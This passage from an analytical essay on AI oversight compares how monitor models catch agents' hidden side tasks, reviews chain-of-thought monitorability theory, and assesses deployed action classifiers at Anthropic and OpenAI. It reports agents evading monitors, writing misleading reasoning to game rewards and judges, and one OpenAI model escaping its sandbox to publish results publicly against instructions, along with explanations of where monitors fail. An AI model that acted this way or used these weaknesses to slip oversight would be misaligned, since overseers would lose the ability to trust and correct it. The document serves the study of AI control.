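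That ratio is a capability gap on a logarithmic scale, so, as in the grids, the correlation can't show that the gap has a separate effect. The main measure also counts an agent as successful only if it completed the side task. Weak agents fail more side tasks, so they can look easier to catch than they are. METR removed this problem in a second comparison that used only completed side tasks.

The way METR set its thresholds also limits what the test can show about deference. For each pair of models, METR chose the suspicion score above which the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs. If a monitor trusted strong agents and halved the suspicion score of everything they did, the threshold would halve too, and the monitor would catch exactly as many side tasks as before. METR's results therefore show how well a monitor can tell a strong agent's side tasks from its innocent work, but they don't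 show whether it trusts strong agents more in general. If an operator used one fixed threshold for all agents, that trust could make the monitor miss more side tasks.

Traces helped the monitors much more with one agent than with the other:

| Agent | Average catch rate without the trace | Average catch rate with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

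METR first reported a gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5 and corrected it to 28 in July 2026. It had GPT-5's full traces but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain the difference. However, monitors already caught Claude often without the summaries. The table's rows also cover different sets of runs. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models read GPT-5's traces, so the 80% doesn't show how well another developer's models would read them.

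Monitors of different strength tended to fail in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability of 0 to a run in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool that looks for security holes. In a run whose main task was to get a secret out of another model, GPT-4o noticed the same tool but decided it could be part of the search for the secret. METR says monitors fairly often noticed unrelated behaviour but did not find it suspicious enough to flag. Even GPT-5 excused odd extra steps that METR thinks a person would have questioned. GPT-4o seems to have come up with its excuse itself, so this is leniency more than deference to an argument from the agent. Such an excuse would be hard to sustain if the trace mentioned the side task.

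Traces can also make a record too long for a weak monitor to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fit 23% of the records into its context, and METR counted each of those as a probability of 0. Most of the records that were too long for a monitor included traces. On the runs that every monitor could read, every monitor caught the agents more easily when their reasoning was visible.

The test is small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. METR didn't train the agents to hide what they were doing, or spend much effort on getting the best performance from the agents or the monitors. It set each threshold from about six innocent runs, so the rates for individual agent-monitor pairs are very uncertain. Most agents acted quite openly, and a strong agent that had practised concealment might evade monitors much more often.

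### Two sources of monitor error

A monitor that reads only a trace has to do two things. It must work out what the agent is going to do, and then judge whether that would be bad. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give each step its own error term. Let π be the agent's actual probabilities for each output after a given prompt and trace, and q the monitor's estimate of them. Let g be the correct judgment of an output and v the monitor's judgment. Then

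total error ≤ average KL(π ‖ q) + average KL(g ‖ v)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when they match. Anwar and colleagues call the first term the information gap and the second the elicitation error. In the payment example, a monitor has an information gap if it reads "reuse the key" and wrongly expects the code to keep one reference number. It has an elicitation error if it correctly expects a new number for each attempt but doesn't see that customers would pay twice.

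The difference in accuracy between this monitor and an ideal one that reads the same trace is at most √(2 × total error). This limit is loose. For example, if the agent has a 90% chance of cheating after some trace and the monitor estimates 80%, the divergence is about 0.037, which allows a loss of up to 27 percentage points. But both monitors would predict cheating, so the actual loss is zero. When the total error is above 0.5, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and is uninformative. The split is therefore more useful for sorting errors than for predicting their number.

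Anwar and colleagues classify a monitor's distraction by misleading rationalisations as elicitation error, so deference also falls in that category. They expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because models aren't yet good at hiding reasoning inside innocent text. It should shrink with a more capable monitor, more thinking time or better instructions, which fits OpenAI's results. To reduce the information gap, an operator would have to choose a monitor that predicts the agent better, or train one on examples of the agent's traces and outputs.

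Elicitation error and the information gap could both grow as an agent becomes more capable than its monitor. Elicitation error depends on the monitor's ability and on how subtle the agent's bad outputs are, so it could rise even if the difference in capability itself has no effect. The information gap depends on how the two models relate. It is zero when a model monitors itself, and it should grow if a stronger agent skips steps that a weaker monitor needs or reasons in its own shorthand. An equally capable monitor from another developer might also misread that shorthand, so relative strength isn't the only factor.

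Using a copy of the agent as the monitor removes the information gap, but the copy may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent is scheming, its copy may be too. An operator who wants a trusted monitor has to accept that it will misunderstand some of the agent's reasoning.

A monitor that sees the finished output doesn't need to predict it, so in this framework the information gap disappears. The trace can still help a weak monitor a lot because, as Anwar and colleagues note, the relevant facts may be easier to extract from the trace than from the output. A proof or a long program may contain everything needed to find the fault, but a reader still needs enough skill to find it. This is probably the main reason GPT-4o gained so much.

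Anwar and colleagues' experiments don't test how either term changes with the capability gap, but they show that a trace can mislead a monitor even without a gap. In two of their main tests, the agent and the monitor both started as the same 7-billion-parameter model. One test used hard mathematics problems with a flaw that rewarded any negative answer. The agent learned to write what looked like real working and then give a negative number, even though its reward didn't depend on the monitor. Its traces became even more misleading when it was rewarded for satisfying the monitor.

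So leaving traces alone doesn't guarantee that they stay honest. This result is more pessimistic than OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of its large training runs. The results may differ because the small agents had an easy hack that took no reasoning, and their monitor couldn't see the answers. Adding a reward for traces that made the output predictable prevented most of the damage.

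### When a trace is evidence

An agent's reasoning can also persuade a monitor that failed work succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering an agent's reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, can sharply raise the rate at which model judges approve failed work. The judges saw the same actions both times, so an inability to understand those actions can't explain the extra approvals.

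These findings are consistent if a trace's value as evidence depends on how it was produced. A trace is good evidence when the agent needs to write down its reasoning to do the task, because leaving out the plan would make the agent worse at carrying it out. Even then, the trace may not be enough, because Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can contain information about the output but none about the property the monitor cares about. For example, a trace might explain how long the retry loop waits between attempts without mentioning reference numbers. The monitor must also be able to follow the reasoning and, ideally, compare it with what the agent did.

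A reasoning trace works as an explanation when something has adapted it to its reader. Training the agent against a monitor does this most directly, and instructing the agent to evade a monitor may do it too. A trace written after the agent has settled on an answer can also be little more than a justification. The monitor may not be able to tell whether a trace hides a plan, because such a trace can look the same as one from an agent with no plan.

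Admissions in an agent's reasoning deserve more weight than reassurances. An agent has little reason to write that it will skip the tests unless it is considering doing so, and a monitor can then check whether it did. But an agent can easily write that everything is in order even when it isn't. To account for this, the monitor could score the actions alone, then score them again with the reasoning, and keep the more suspicious score. Reading the reasoning could then raise the monitor's suspicion but not lower it. If each score alone would wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs, the combination would flag between 5% and 10%, including runs where the reasoning correctly explains an action that looked suspicious. Some products withhold the agent's reasoning from the monitor, which also prevents the reasoning from persuading it, but the monitor then misses any admissions.

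None of this helps if agents stop writing down the information a monitor needs. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means that the trace contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. That is a loss of faithfulness, and a stronger monitor can't recover information missing from the trace.

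OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of Astra's class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports seeing no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

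Greater capability may not be the cause. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times so the model can do more computation before it writes each word. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

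A weak monitor would then have to rely on the agent's actions, which it has the most trouble judging. But *Back to Basics* found that hints from formal analysis tools improved weak monitors' detection of a stronger agent's attacks even with all of the agent's reasoning removed.

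## What deployed monitoring systems show

Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how well the check works, but few outsiders have verified them.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. The user's rules come first and can allow or forbid particular commands, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code then approves actions that only read data, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the launch of helper agents. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After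 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Under this order, the classifier would never have reviewed the faulty payment code in the first section, because the agent would have been editing a file inside the project. Developers can inspect and undo such edits later. The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A monitor can flag that deletion without matching the agent's programming skill, so a capability gap probably matters less here than in the grids.

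### Withholding the agent's explanations

Claude Code shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's prose and reasoning, the descriptions attached to the commands, and the tool results. Without the prose, the agent can't argue for approval by claiming, for example, that it owns the files it is about to delete. Anthropic removes the tool results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions.

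Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. It did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The first comparison is the closest that any of these companies comes to measuring deference in a deployed monitor. But Anthropic gives no figures for it, and the fuller version added the agent's arguments and the tool results together, which also made the record much longer. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record may simply be easier to read. Replacing the agent's prose with neutral text of the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did with reasoning traces, would separate the effect of deference from that of length.

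Withholding text also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. It can't see any admissions in the trace either. Anthropic regards trace monitoring as a complement to auto mode, since each can catch behaviour that the other misses.

### False alarms and missed actions

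The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reads the same material, reasons about it, and can overturn the block. Anthropic published these results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
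| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate could be higher for dangerous actions in general, because the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. This leaves out actions too subtle for people to notice, which one would expect more often from a stronger agent.

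Reasoning removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also overturned about 11% of the correct blocks on the real actions. In the earlier formula for persuasion, d is 0.934 and h is about 0.11. The agent said nothing to the classifier here, so a monitor can drop a correct objection even when the agent hasn't argued against it.

Whether the second stage is too lenient depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage does more good than harm as long as missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so losing a production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad.

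In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent's explanations can't have caused these misses, which look more like excessive deference to the user's supposed wishes. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

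Better information reduced a different set of errors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Some of the original misses therefore came from a lack of information, as in Xu's tests.

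### What human approval rates show

Anthropic's main reason for auto mode is that users approve nearly every permission prompt. It first reported an approval rate of 93%. In August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans, it put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users approve by reflex. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

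As with the code reviewer in the first section, a high approval rate alone doesn't show deference. If 3% of the commands were unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The comparison with plans doesn't show deference either, since a user may reject a plan just to improve it.

An automated reviewer can have a high approval rate and still catch most actions that the user wouldn't want. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, but rejected 90.3% of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes.

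Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

Anthropic's counts also show how much the two kinds of reviewer overlap:

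| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding one of these testers to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate deference. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have clicked without reading. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline could be due to fatigue or trust, since a long run of harmless commands is some evidence that the next one is harmless too. Telling some testers halfway through that a different agent had taken over would help separate these explanations.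 If trust in the first agent caused the decline, those testers should become more careful, whereas fatigue should persist.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model rated 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual sessions might therefore contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

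### Has the gap between classifier and agent widened?

Anthropic changed both models over time:

| Period | Classifier | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 announcement | Not named | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in a test of hostile instructions |
| Current documentation | Sonnet 5 by default, with exceptions, and an unnamed model where Anthropic's servers do the review | Models including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and later, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models |

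According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode launched with two agent models. The classifier was the same model as one of them, Sonnet 4.6, and came from the same generation as the other. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to Sonnet 5, so the monitor has not stayed fixed while the agents improved. The capability gap between monitor and agent may still have widened for some users, because auto mode now also covers the Fable models, but Anthropic gives no measure of it.

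A monitor that nobody upgraded would fall behind quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, reported in September 2026 that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. If an agent keeps pace with the best models and its monitor starts g points behind, the gap after t years is

g + 14t

A monitor that starts level with the agent would be 7 points behind after six months and 14 after a year. If the operator replaced it every six months with a model as good as the agent, the gap would average 3.5 points. If the operator always chose a cheaper model that started 5 points behind, the gap would grow from 5 to 12 points before each replacement.

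No published result shows how many missed errors these index points correspond to. The index also measures general ability, which may be a poor guide to how well a monitor judges whether a user authorised a command. If the same monitor missed more errors as agents got stronger, it would be unclear whether the cause was the gap between them or the agent's own strength.

Anthropic has not yet published a new figure to compare with the original 17%. Repeating the test on the same 52 actions would measure improvement in the classifier, but would miss any new kinds of mistakes that stronger agents make. Anthropic could learn more by having Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each review saved actions from both older and newer agents. Users can already choose the classifier, and Anthropic's documentation gives Sonnet 4.6 as the example.

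### OpenAI's monitors

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it asks to do something outside those limits, a second agent reviews the request. In April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted, so OpenAI accepted a weaker reviewer than it could have used, probably to save time and money. They don't name the model that ran the agent, so the difference in capability between the agent and its reviewer is unknown.

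According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's updates to the user and the results of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic withholds the hidden reasoning too, but it also withholds the agent's explanations. OpenAI's reviewer therefore reads the text that an agent could most easily use to persuade it, without the reasoning that might reveal a bad plan. However, it also has more facts for judging a request, and it can run read-only checks. OpenAI has published no comparison with and without the agent's updates. Its testers found that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often this happened or whether the agent's own words were responsible.

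Their 90.3% detection rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures because it comes from synthetic cases, and Anthropic's classifier did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products in July 2026 by planting hostile instructions in material that the agents read. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models (about two attacks in 2,160, if that average covers the same three models), so the classifier had few attacks to stop. The attackers developed their attacks against an older Claude model, so the test may not show how well either product would withstand attacks designed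 for it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem that better review of individual actions might not solve. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at the same kind of obstacle.

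OpenAI noticed that each step in an agent's run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor could therefore judge every step correctly on the evidence it has, without deferring to the agent, and still allow the harm. A more persistent agent gets more chances to produce such a sequence, so an agent's strength can weaken oversight even if the monitor treats all agents alike.

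OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It published no percentages, and the model didn't always misbehave in the same way when the failures were replayed.

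In September 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't name the model behind either monitor. If it uses its best models for this, as the essay on untrusted monitoring reported, the capability gap between monitor and agent may be close to zero. Astra's less revealing traces would still limit what such a monitor could catch.
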